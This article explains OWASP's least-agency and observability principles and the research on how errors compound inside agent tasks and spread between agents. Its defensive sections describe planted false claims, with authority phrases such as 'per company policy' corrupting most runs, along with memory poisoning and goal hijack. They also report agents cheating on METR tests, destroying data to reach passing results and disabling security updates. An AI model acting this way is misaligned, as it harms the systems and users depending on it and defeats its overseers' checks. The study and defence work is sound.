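# Least agency and observability: limiting and watching AI agents so that small faults stay small

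## AI agents, faults and the two principles

Least agency and strong observability are two design principles for software built around AI agents. Least agency means giving an agent only the functions, permissions and freedom to act without being asked that its task needs. Strong observability means keeping records that let an engineer work out what the agent did and why. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security community, put both forward in December 2025 alongside a list of the ten main risks of agents. Agents take many actions in a row with little human checking, so a small early mistake can damage other systems before anyone checks it.

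### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing its own next steps toward a goal. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function that the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a database, an email account or a firewall. To call a tool, the model produces a short piece of text naming the tool and the values to pass to it, and an ordinary program around the model runs the function.

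Suppose a company sets up an agent to watch its network for attacks. One trip round the loop goes like this:

1. An engineer writes the goal (watch this traffic, report attacks) and connects two tools, a log search and a way to send alerts.
2. Traffic to one server jumps. The program sends the model the goal, the traffic figures and a description of each tool.
3. The model answers with a tool call: search the last hour of connection records for that server.
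4. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text.
5. The program calls the model again with the longer text, and the model picks the next step, which may be another search, an alert or a decision to stop.

The last three steps repeat until the model finishes or the program stops it. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, distinguishes agent systems by this repetition, in which each call to the model draws on the output of earlier calls. A wrong result from the log search is therefore still in the text when the model chooses what to do next.

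The main difference between AI agents and conventional automation is that nobody writes an agent's sequence of steps in advance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance it wrote with agencies from four other countries, describes agents as systems that pursue underspecified objectives and make long-term plans without continuous human intervention.

Most working agents have more parts than this. Memory is text that the program stores and gives back to the model later, such as saved documents or summaries of past work, so a false entry from Monday can affect a decision on Friday. Some agents can also create sub-agents that each take one piece of the job. An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the work among them and collects their results. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes four stages of development: chatbots, a single agent with tools and memory, an orchestrator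 with sub-agents, and lately agents that call other companies' agents and tools over the internet. With each stage, more of what an agent reads comes from other agents, and a person is less likely to have read it first.

### From a fault to a cascading failure

Sotiropoulos co-leads OWASP's work on agents, and one example in those slides shows how one agent's error can spread to others. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. The defence agents downstream treat the alert as authoritative and run their automated playbooks, which are prepared sequences of emergency measures. They shut down systems, cut off parts of the network and deny service to users, so the company causes its own outage.

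A fault is the initial defect, such as a wrong belief, a bad tool result, a misread instruction or a planted falsehood. In this case, it is the detection agent's misreading of the traffic. A failure is the point at which a system visibly stops doing what it should, which here is when users can no longer reach the service. Between the two, the system may look normal, since the alert is well formed and the playbooks run as written. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes how a system in this state can be "working as designed" while it takes steps that a human would be unlikely to approve.

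In a cascading failure, a fault passes from part to part and causes more harm than it would alone. If the detection agent had reported only to a human analyst, its mistake might have wasted a few minutes of the analyst's time.

Blast radius means everything that can be damaged if one component goes wrong, and it is easy to underestimate. The detection agent in the example reads logs and sends alerts, and it may have no permission to change anything. But its blast radius includes every system that the defence agents can switch off, because they act on its alerts without checking them. An audit of only the detection agent's own permissions would miss this and rate the agent as nearly harmless.

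Sotiropoulos leaves open how the false alert arose. The model could have hallucinated it, meaning produced it without any basis, or an attacker could have planted it. Everything after the alert is the same in both cases, which is why security and reliability work overlap so much here. SC Media, a trade publication, reports that OWASP similarly describes cascading failure as an initial defect that is amplified into system-wide impact, with rapid spread as one of its visible symptoms.

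The line between a cascade and an ordinary failure is partly a matter of convention. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented agent failures, counts an incident as cascading when a fault travels beyond its origin, across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. By that rule, an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes one database has failed badly but has not set off a cascade, unless the damage spreads from there. The registry's categories can overlap, and 350 of the 451 incidents coded against OWASP's list have more than one code. Overlap makes particular sense for cascades, since the word describes how a fault spread, not what the fault was.

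### How OWASP arrived at the principles

Least agency builds on the older idea of excessive agency, which OWASP included in its first list for language-model applications. OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model malfunction. The definition assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong and focuses on what it can do when it is. OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, often in combination.

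The entry has climbed as models have gained tools. Pomaranski's *Excessive agency vs. least agency* reports that it was eighth in the 2023–24 list, sixth in 2025 and third in 2026. OWASP (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion for the 2026 edition. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, says that the experts and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells protection against this sort of risk, so his remark deserves some skepticism, though the higher ranking does not depend on it.

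By 2025 the project's leaders thought that one entry was not enough to cover the subject. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario recall in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they had already covered excessive agency but felt they had to go deeper into agents. From February 2025 their group published a taxonomy of threats, a guide to threat modelling and advice for developers. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed in a document dated 9 December (OWASP, 2025). In a press release the next day, OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors and a review board that included members from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

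The ten entries carry codes that begin with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative:

| Code | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is working toward |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent ends up with more authority than it should have |
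| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or package is hostile or compromised |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory steers later tasks |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads across linked agents and the harm grows |
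| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds convincing |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and acts on its own |

Most of these start with an attacker, but ASI08 need not. Sotiropoulos's one-line definition of it begins with a single fault or a malicious event. ASI08 was also one of the thinner entries at launch. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the ten risks are not theoretical and attach a named incident to six of them, but not to ASI08. The false-alert example comes with no company or date, so it is best taken as a scenario.

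Accounts of the document describe least agency slightly differently. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as granting agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Pomaranski, an engineer at the security company ThreatLocker, describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. Both concern how much freedom to give an agent, but Pomaranski's version also raises the question of whether to use one at all. In the false-alert case, a company applying TechRepublic's version might allow the detection agent only to raise alerts. If it applied Pomaranski's, it might find that a fixed traffic threshold, with no language model, works well enough.

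Strong observability has had less attention. HUMAN Security, a company that helps websites manage visiting bots and agents, takes OWASP's term to cover an agent's actions, the reasons behind them, and the tools and identities it works with. The reasons are the hardest of these to record, since an ordinary server log holds only actions and times. In slides from the month after the launch, Sotiropoulos states both ideas as prohibitions on giving agents broad privileges or open-ended tools and on running them without telemetry, the stream of records that a running program sends out about itself.

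The two principles are needed together because least agency limits how much a fault can affect, while observability shortens the time it goes unnoticed. A defence agent allowed to isolate only one server can still keep the wrong server offline all night if nobody is watching, and a complete record of a network-wide shutdown doesn't reduce the number of machines affected.

OWASP already made much the same distinction in its text on excessive agency. It lists cutting an agent's tools and permissions among the measures that prevent the problem, and puts logging and rate limits under a separate heading, as measures that will not prevent it but can limit the damage. Advice on ASI08 mixes the two kinds of measure. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* works through the entry's ten guidelines for a small health-data application. Some restrict the agent through isolation and short-lived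 credentials. Others call for checking output before it moves downstream, and for monitoring that can slow or pause a fast-spreading command.

### The five governments' advice

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their advice is blunter than OWASP's. They say organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. For repetitive work, they also suggest looking at alternatives first, including dropping low-value processes.

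They give several reasons for this caution. Security tools for agents have gaps, and the relevant standards are immature. Controls designed for human staff do not always work for software that acts by itself. The parts of an agent system also depend on each other so closely that small, unnoticed incompatibilities can bring down the whole system.

One of their scenarios, unlike the false alert, begins without any false belief. A small flaw in the orchestration causes a group of agents to keep replanning and handing vague subtasks to one another. Tool calls and messages pile up until the system runs short of resources. Parts of it begin to fail, agents fill the gaps with hallucinated output, and the agents downstream accept that output as true. An outside tool, malicious or merely misconfigured, then makes things worse. In a shorter example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables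 security updates because they require a reboot. The fault is in the goal, and every later step follows logically from it.

The agencies' rule limits agents to low-risk tasks, whereas least agency takes the task as given and fits the agent's powers to it. Under least agency, an agent whose job is to isolate infected machines would get the power to isolate machines. Under a strict reading of the agencies' guidance, the defence agents in OWASP's example should not exist in that form, because cutting off parts of a live network is not low-risk. Agents already exceed this limit in practice. The agencies acknowledge in their opening lines that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical work there.

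## How one mistake grows within a single agent's task

Before a fault can spread to other systems, it has to last inside the task where it began. The simplest model treats a task as a chain of n steps. Each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result, so the task succeeds with probability p^n. For 100 steps, that is about 37% if p = 0.99 and about 90% if p = 0.999.

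The same formula gives the length of task an agent can manage at a chosen success rate s. Solving p^n = s for n gives n = ln(s) / ln(p). The last column below uses s = 0.5.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | about 6,900 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task a model can manage ten times longer. They note that the formula assumes every step has the same chance of being correct, regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself. Neither assumption describes real agents well. Agents repair some of their mistakes,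 so one wrong step need not ruin the task, but a wrong step also makes later mistakes more likely.

### Self-conditioning

To measure how well models carry out a plan, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

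They ran this on seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and told them to answer without showing any working. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept that share above half until turn 69.

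Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, which might have been due to the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the chat history to include wrong earlier answers at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length caused some of the drop. With more wrong answers in the history, accuracy fell further. They call it self-conditioning when a model makes more errors because its context, the text it is working from, contains its own earlier errors. They suggest this happens because training teaches a model to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

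Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, got worse as the researchers added errors to the history, though they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors.

Thinking, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, did solve the problem, at least on this task. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, weakens the tendency to continue a pattern. Another is that the reasoning from earlier turns drops out of the context, so the model works on each turn afresh. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while GPT-5 with thinking could add 2,176 with an accuracy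 of at least 80%. By the compounding formula, that requires an accuracy of about 99.99% per step.

Asking a model to check itself was much less effective. The researchers told models to recheck the previous total before each new turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows (the most text they can take in at once), and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

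Shortening the context worked better. Gemma3-12B lasted longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and smaller windows gave better results. But this task suits the method unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. A network agent that discards its old log searches might lose one it still needs.

Adding up numbers is very different from an agent's ordinary work, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because they rest on short written explanations of why each agent failed.

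### Errors in real agent runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on realistic work. It covers 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use (tasks in a terminal) and bioinformatics. For the first two fields, human-checked labels marked every step as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

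Self-conditioning probably doesn't account for all of that jump. Some tasks are hard throughout, and a weak model on a hard task will make several mistakes in a row whatever its context contains. Sinha and colleagues could rule this out because they changed only the history, but Rahman and colleagues could not, because they were observing runs as they happened. In either case, the errors come in bursts. *World Model Science* (2026) also finds that errors depend on earlier errors and come in bursts, which are limited in size but get larger as tasks get longer.

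As a run goes on, a larger share of an agent's mistakes are consequences of earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues used AI judges to separate these from fresh errors, which made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. The most common mistakes were faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, but only 35% of these were fresh, compared with 69% of reasoning errors and 74% of memory errors. An engineer who fixes the invalid command at step 40 may therefore leave in place the bad assumption at step 12 that caused it. In about 43% of failed runs, however, there was no single decisive mistake, and things went wrong gradually.

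In software engineering and computer use, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that was correct when judged by itself.

### How a wrong belief outlives its step

Self-conditioning concerns new mistakes. In the running-sum experiment, an update counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total was already wrong. But an old mistake left uncorrected can do harm even if it causes no new ones.

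Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied this with a 400-step ledger, using the small model Qwen3-8B with thinking off. At each step the model had to spot whether a record had appeared before, process the current record (mostly copying a code and adding two numbers) and raise a counter by one. Serval scored these components separately, and they failed at different rates:

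- The chance of a first mistake in spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model missed records from far back, and it also began to report new records as old ones.
- Errors in processing the current record stayed roughly steady, though the data do not exclude a modest rise.
- The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps.

A single value of p would hide these differences. The counter had a perfect score, but it failed in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each step. This matters for agents with memory, because memory systems work by adding text to the context.

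In another test, Serval raised one counter value in the model's own history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the false value 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In 15 runs where irrelevant text had already broken the counter, five never returned to the true count after one reminder, and four more returned to it but later lost it again. The experimenter supplied the true count, having known it in advance, but a working agent would need another source it could trust.

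Memory can carry a wrong belief much further than this. Suppose the network-watching agent searches the logs for a server, and the search times out and returns nothing. The agent wrongly concludes that no outside machine contacted the server, but the timeout message is still in the context, where a later step might notice it. When the context fills, the program asks the model for a summary, which keeps the conclusion and leaves out the timeout. The agent saves the summary to a file, and three days later a new session reads it and takes the conclusion as fact. Careful reasoning won't help much at that point, because the evidence against the claim is gone. To find the mistake, the agent would have to search the logs again, and it has no obvious reason to.

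*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses the term "history error accumulation" for cases where an agent stores something wrong and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. The stored item may be a table, a database layout, a half-finished code edit or a hypothesis. The final output can then be internally consistent but wrong, for instance when every calculation uses the wrong column. As the stored material grows more complex, agents also tend to patch small parts of it instead of rechecking its underlying assumptions.

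An attacker can start the same process by planting the false entry. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn that lasting context and multi-step tool use can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole run.

### When agents recover

Agents can finish long tasks even though the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If a step goes wrong 3% of the time, an agent will get through 100 steps without a mistake only about 5% of the time. Agents that regularly complete such tasks must therefore be making many errors that don't cause the task to fail.

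The formula can allow for repairs. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, a task of n steps succeeds with probability roughly (1 − e(1 − r))^n. With 1% errors and no repairs, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. If the agent repairs nine mistakes in ten, that rises to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

How often agents recover from a mistake varies widely by type of task. Across the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task after a first mistake in 30.5% of cases. Nearly three-quarters of those runs were terminal tasks, where the rate was only 19%. In software engineering it was 72%, even though the agents missed the mistake in their own reasoning 76% of the time, because it showed up in a failing test or an error message. When nothing had visibly broken, agents noticed a first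 mistake in only about one run in seven. These recovery rates are also generous, since they count some runs that destroyed data on the way to a passing result.

*ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, reports a similar result. Most agents eventually got past explicit errors, sometimes by retrying over and over, but they forgot details and skipped later steps when no error message prompted them.

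It is less clear that better models will fix this by themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable and can make answers worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find by rereading their work. The thinking results from Sinha and colleagues are some evidence against this pessimism, but their task left no room for deep errors.

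### Task length and reliability in 2026

The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use.

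By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The tests were running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating also made the results harder to interpret. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

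*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving on work that a program can check, but their judgment lagged behind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This fits the evidence on recovery, since an agent gets little feedback on work that nobody can quickly mark as right or wrong.

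Agents succeed less often in AI companies' internal data than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the shorter tasks take 100 steps (an assumption, since OpenAI measures them in human hours), the effective p, which counts only mistakes the agent failed to repair, rose from about 98.5% to 99.2%.

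The same figures don't fit the compounding formula. If every hour carried the same risk, doubling a task's length would square its success rate, and 46% would drop to about 21%. OpenAI's estimate for the longer tasks is 35%. On short tasks, the success rate is lower than the formula predicts. A 46% success rate at three hours implies 80% at about 50 minutes, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts OpenAI's 80% mark at only 16 minutes, even after adjusting it upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Naam puts Google's mark at about nine minutes, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark.

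The most likely explanation is that the risk depends more on which task the agent gets than on how many steps it takes. METR's data are consistent with this. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning an agent will not help much with a task it always fails.

A company that lets an agent act unsupervised will usually want a success rate far above 50% or 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Under the compounding formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. The real figure could well be lower, given how often agents fail at short tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

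## How errors spread between agents

A mistake can spread beyond the task where it began as soon as another agent reads it. The second agent is often less able to spot the mistake than the one that made it, because it usually sees only the conclusion and not the failed search or bad arithmetic behind it. Whether the error then spreads further depends on how readily agents accept each other's claims, how often they drop a claim they have accepted, and which agents read each other's messages.

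### A model of contagion

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines these three things in a model similar to one for an infectious disease. The model tracks a single false claim, such as the wrong version number for a piece of software, through a team of agents. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

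The model has four ingredients:

- The network lists who reads whom. Agent i reads agent j if j's output goes into i's context.
- s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t. The average over all agents is the coverage.
- β (beta) is the chance that reading one agent that holds the claim makes the reader adopt it in the next round.
- δ (delta) is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. It covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks.

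Each round, every teammate that an agent reads has one chance to pass on the claim. The agent stays clean only if all of those chances fail, so its probability of catching the claim is

f_i = 1 − (1 − β·s_1)(1 − β·s_2)…

with one bracket for each agent it reads. The probability that it holds the claim in the next round is then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·f_i

The first term covers the case where the agent already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers new adoption. With β at 0.37, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after reading one teammate that holds it, and 60% of the time after reading two. The model doesn't account for the possibility that one teammate copied the other.

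While few agents hold the claim, the chances from different teammates nearly add up, and the equation reduces to a simple condition for early growth:

β·ρ > δ

Here ρ (rho) is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. The calculation gives every agent the number 1 and then, in each round, replaces each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. In a team of six agents that all read one another, each agent reads five others, so 1 becomes 5, then 25, then 125, and the radius is 5.

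Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025 to a team of five agents who all read one another. If the same values hold for six, βρ is 1.85, which is 74 times δ. No recovery rate could stop early growth in that team, because δ cannot exceed 1. If one agent starts with the claim, coverage begins at 17% and, according to the full equation, rises to 47% after one round, 80% after two and 95% after three.

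The fit comes from 20 trials of five rounds each, in which the "error" was a random codeword. An agent counted as infected once its output contained the exact codeword, but copying a codeword is not the same as believing a false claim. The researchers also fitted the model to logs from realistic tasks in which they had planted false claims, and got a β of 0.36 for AutoGen, a framework whose agents share one conversation, and 0.27 for CAMEL, which works in a similar way.

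### The one-way chain

The growth condition works less well for a pipeline, where each agent passes its work to the next and nobody reports back. These are the fits for three teams of five agents:

| Who reads whom | β | δ | Spectral radius | Is βρ above δ? | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | Yes | 98% |
| A hub exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | Yes | 100% |
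| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | No | 92% |

The chain has a radius of zero because its first agent reads no other agent. In the summing procedure, the first agent's number drops to 0 after one round, the second agent's after two, and every number is 0 after five. The numbers in a one-way chain of any length also all fall to 0. The condition therefore predicts no growth for any β, but the codeword reached nearly every agent.

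The condition detects self-reinforcing growth, which requires a loop through which an agent's output eventually comes back to influence it. Without a loop, an error can't keep growing indefinitely, but it can still travel from the first agent to the last. If the pipeline ends with a payment or a software release, a single pass is enough to cause harm.

For a chain, the probability β that an error survives each handoff is more informative. If each agent reads only the one before it, and only once, an error from the first agent reaches the k-th with probability β^(k−1). At a β of 0.92, the fifth agent adopts the error 72% of the time, and an average of 4.3 of the five agents end up with it. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a guarantee for deployment. An engineer who used it as a safety test would approve every one-way pipeline, however likely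 its agents were to adopt errors.

### An error planted in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted an error in teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI put a manager agent at the centre, and AutoGen and CAMEL have the agents share one conversation. The researchers placed the error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the first agent or the manager.

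In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had. Several teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, and these adopted it too. A reviewer that sees only its teammates' work has no way to learn that the notice is out of date.

How far the error spread depended heavily on where it started. When the researchers planted it in the manager, it reached the whole team in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When they planted it in a worker, it reached only 10% of the team in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. Workers in these teams communicate only through the manager, so a worker's error has to get past the manager to reach the other workers.

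The error behind these high infection rates had unusual authority because it was in the standing instructions, which developers train models to follow. In a separate set of tests, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. The claim alone rarely affected the final result, except in MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics, where it succeeded 47% of the time. When they added a phrase such as "per company policy", the claim corrupted at least 85% of runs in five of the frameworks, and between 32% and 52% in CrewAI.

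So β depends on the model, on how a claim is worded, and on who seems to be making it. Attackers can exploit this, but accidental errors often carry the same authority. A manager agent's hallucinated instruction looks like any of its other instructions, and the false alert in OWASP's example came from the agent whose job was to raise alerts.

### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that leaves the team's structure alone and sits between the agents. It handles each message in four steps:

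1. A small language model splits the message into single claims.
2. The program compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through.
3. A claim that contradicts the record goes back to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message.
4. Claims that neither follow from the record nor contradict it are uncertain. A fast mode forwards them with a warning label, a balanced mode checks those from influential agents against outside evidence, and a strict mode checks them all.

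The researchers compared these modes with a cheaper approach in which each agent rereads and revises its own message before sending it. The results are averages over three frameworks and three styles of attack:

| Defence | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recheck their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
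| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

The fast mode provides most of the benefit. Strict checking gains another five percentage points but uses nearly three times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Two existing guards, which the researchers adapted for comparison, kept the error out of more than three-quarters of final results. But they interrupted the work so often that only 11% of runs with one guard and 16% with the other ended with a usable, correct result.

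Detecting the error was not enough by itself. Without the step that blocks bad claims and sends them back, only 3% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no defence at all. That version still did all the screening and used about 35,000 tokens per run.

In LangGraph, the fast mode reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and final coverage fell from 80% to 18%. βρ was still above δ, so the condition for the error to grow was still met, but the error spread slowly enough for the task to finish first. For teams that work in short bursts, slowing an error may be nearly as good as stopping it.

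The defence needs a trusted source to check uncertain claims against, and the researchers built their own knowledge base for these tests. The defence also has to see every message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation has this kind of access only while it governs all the agents involved. When its agents deal with those of suppliers or customers, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

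### Teams compared with single agents

The error amplification factor measures whether a team of agents makes more mistakes than one agent would alone. It is the error of the multi-agent system divided by the error of a single agent on the same work, so a value above 1 means the team did worse. A planted error shows how far a fault can spread, but doesn't provide this comparison.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same total budget for reasoning. In the independent design, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. The other two designs are a debate among equals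 and a hybrid of orchestration and debate.

The best-known result is an amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, compared with 4.4 for central coordination, 5.1 for the hybrid and 7.8 for debate. The 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agents failed 53% of the time, and even a team that failed every task would have failed less than twice as often as a single agent.

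The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. Kim and colleagues estimated them by analysing the text in the agents' execution records, to measure how much extra work came from failures of coordination. For failed tasks, they put amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their paper also contains a measure based on factual errors, and the three give very different impressions:

| What the factor compares | Independent agents | Central coordination |
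|---|---|---|
| Extra work from coordination failures (trace level) | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Failed tasks, from average success rates | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual errors | 1.05 | about 0.77 (average of the three designs with checking) |

The trace-level factor also predicted success poorly. In a regression across all 260 configurations, it had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as how many turns they used. It makes sense to cite the 17.2 figure as a sign that unchecked work causes a lot of wasted effort, but not as a failure rate.

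Independent agents have the highest factor even though they never read each other's messages and so can't pass errors to one another. Their errors reached the final answer because nothing compared their answers before combining them. In 24% of cases in the independent design, agents failed to use information established earlier. The rate was 8% under central coordination, where the orchestrator could notice what was missing.

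This fits with Xie and colleagues' finding about managers. Central coordination is a good defence against workers' errors, because the orchestrator filters out many of them, but a poor one against the orchestrator's own errors, which it broadcasts to everyone. It also takes an average of 28 turns per task, compared with seven for a single agent, for almost the same success rate.

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. On financial analysis, central coordination raised the success rate by 81% relative to a single agent. One agent could look at regulatory news, another at company filings and a third at operations, without waiting for each other. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Crafting an item took a single agent about three steps. The teams divided this work into jobs such as checking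 an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages about it.

### Chains that remove errors

Passing work along a chain can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general-knowledge topics. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new one. The researchers split every answer into claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported them, from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

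The final score divided by the first is about 0.64. The researchers also call this ratio an amplification factor, but it compares the end of a chain with its beginning, so it isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' figures, which compare a team with a separate single agent.

Part of the improvement came from cutting material. Between one agent and the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected and another 19% became less wrong, but 11% disappeared, and 4% had been true until a later agent spoiled or removed them. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents. A shorter answer contains fewer unsupported claims, but it may also be less useful.

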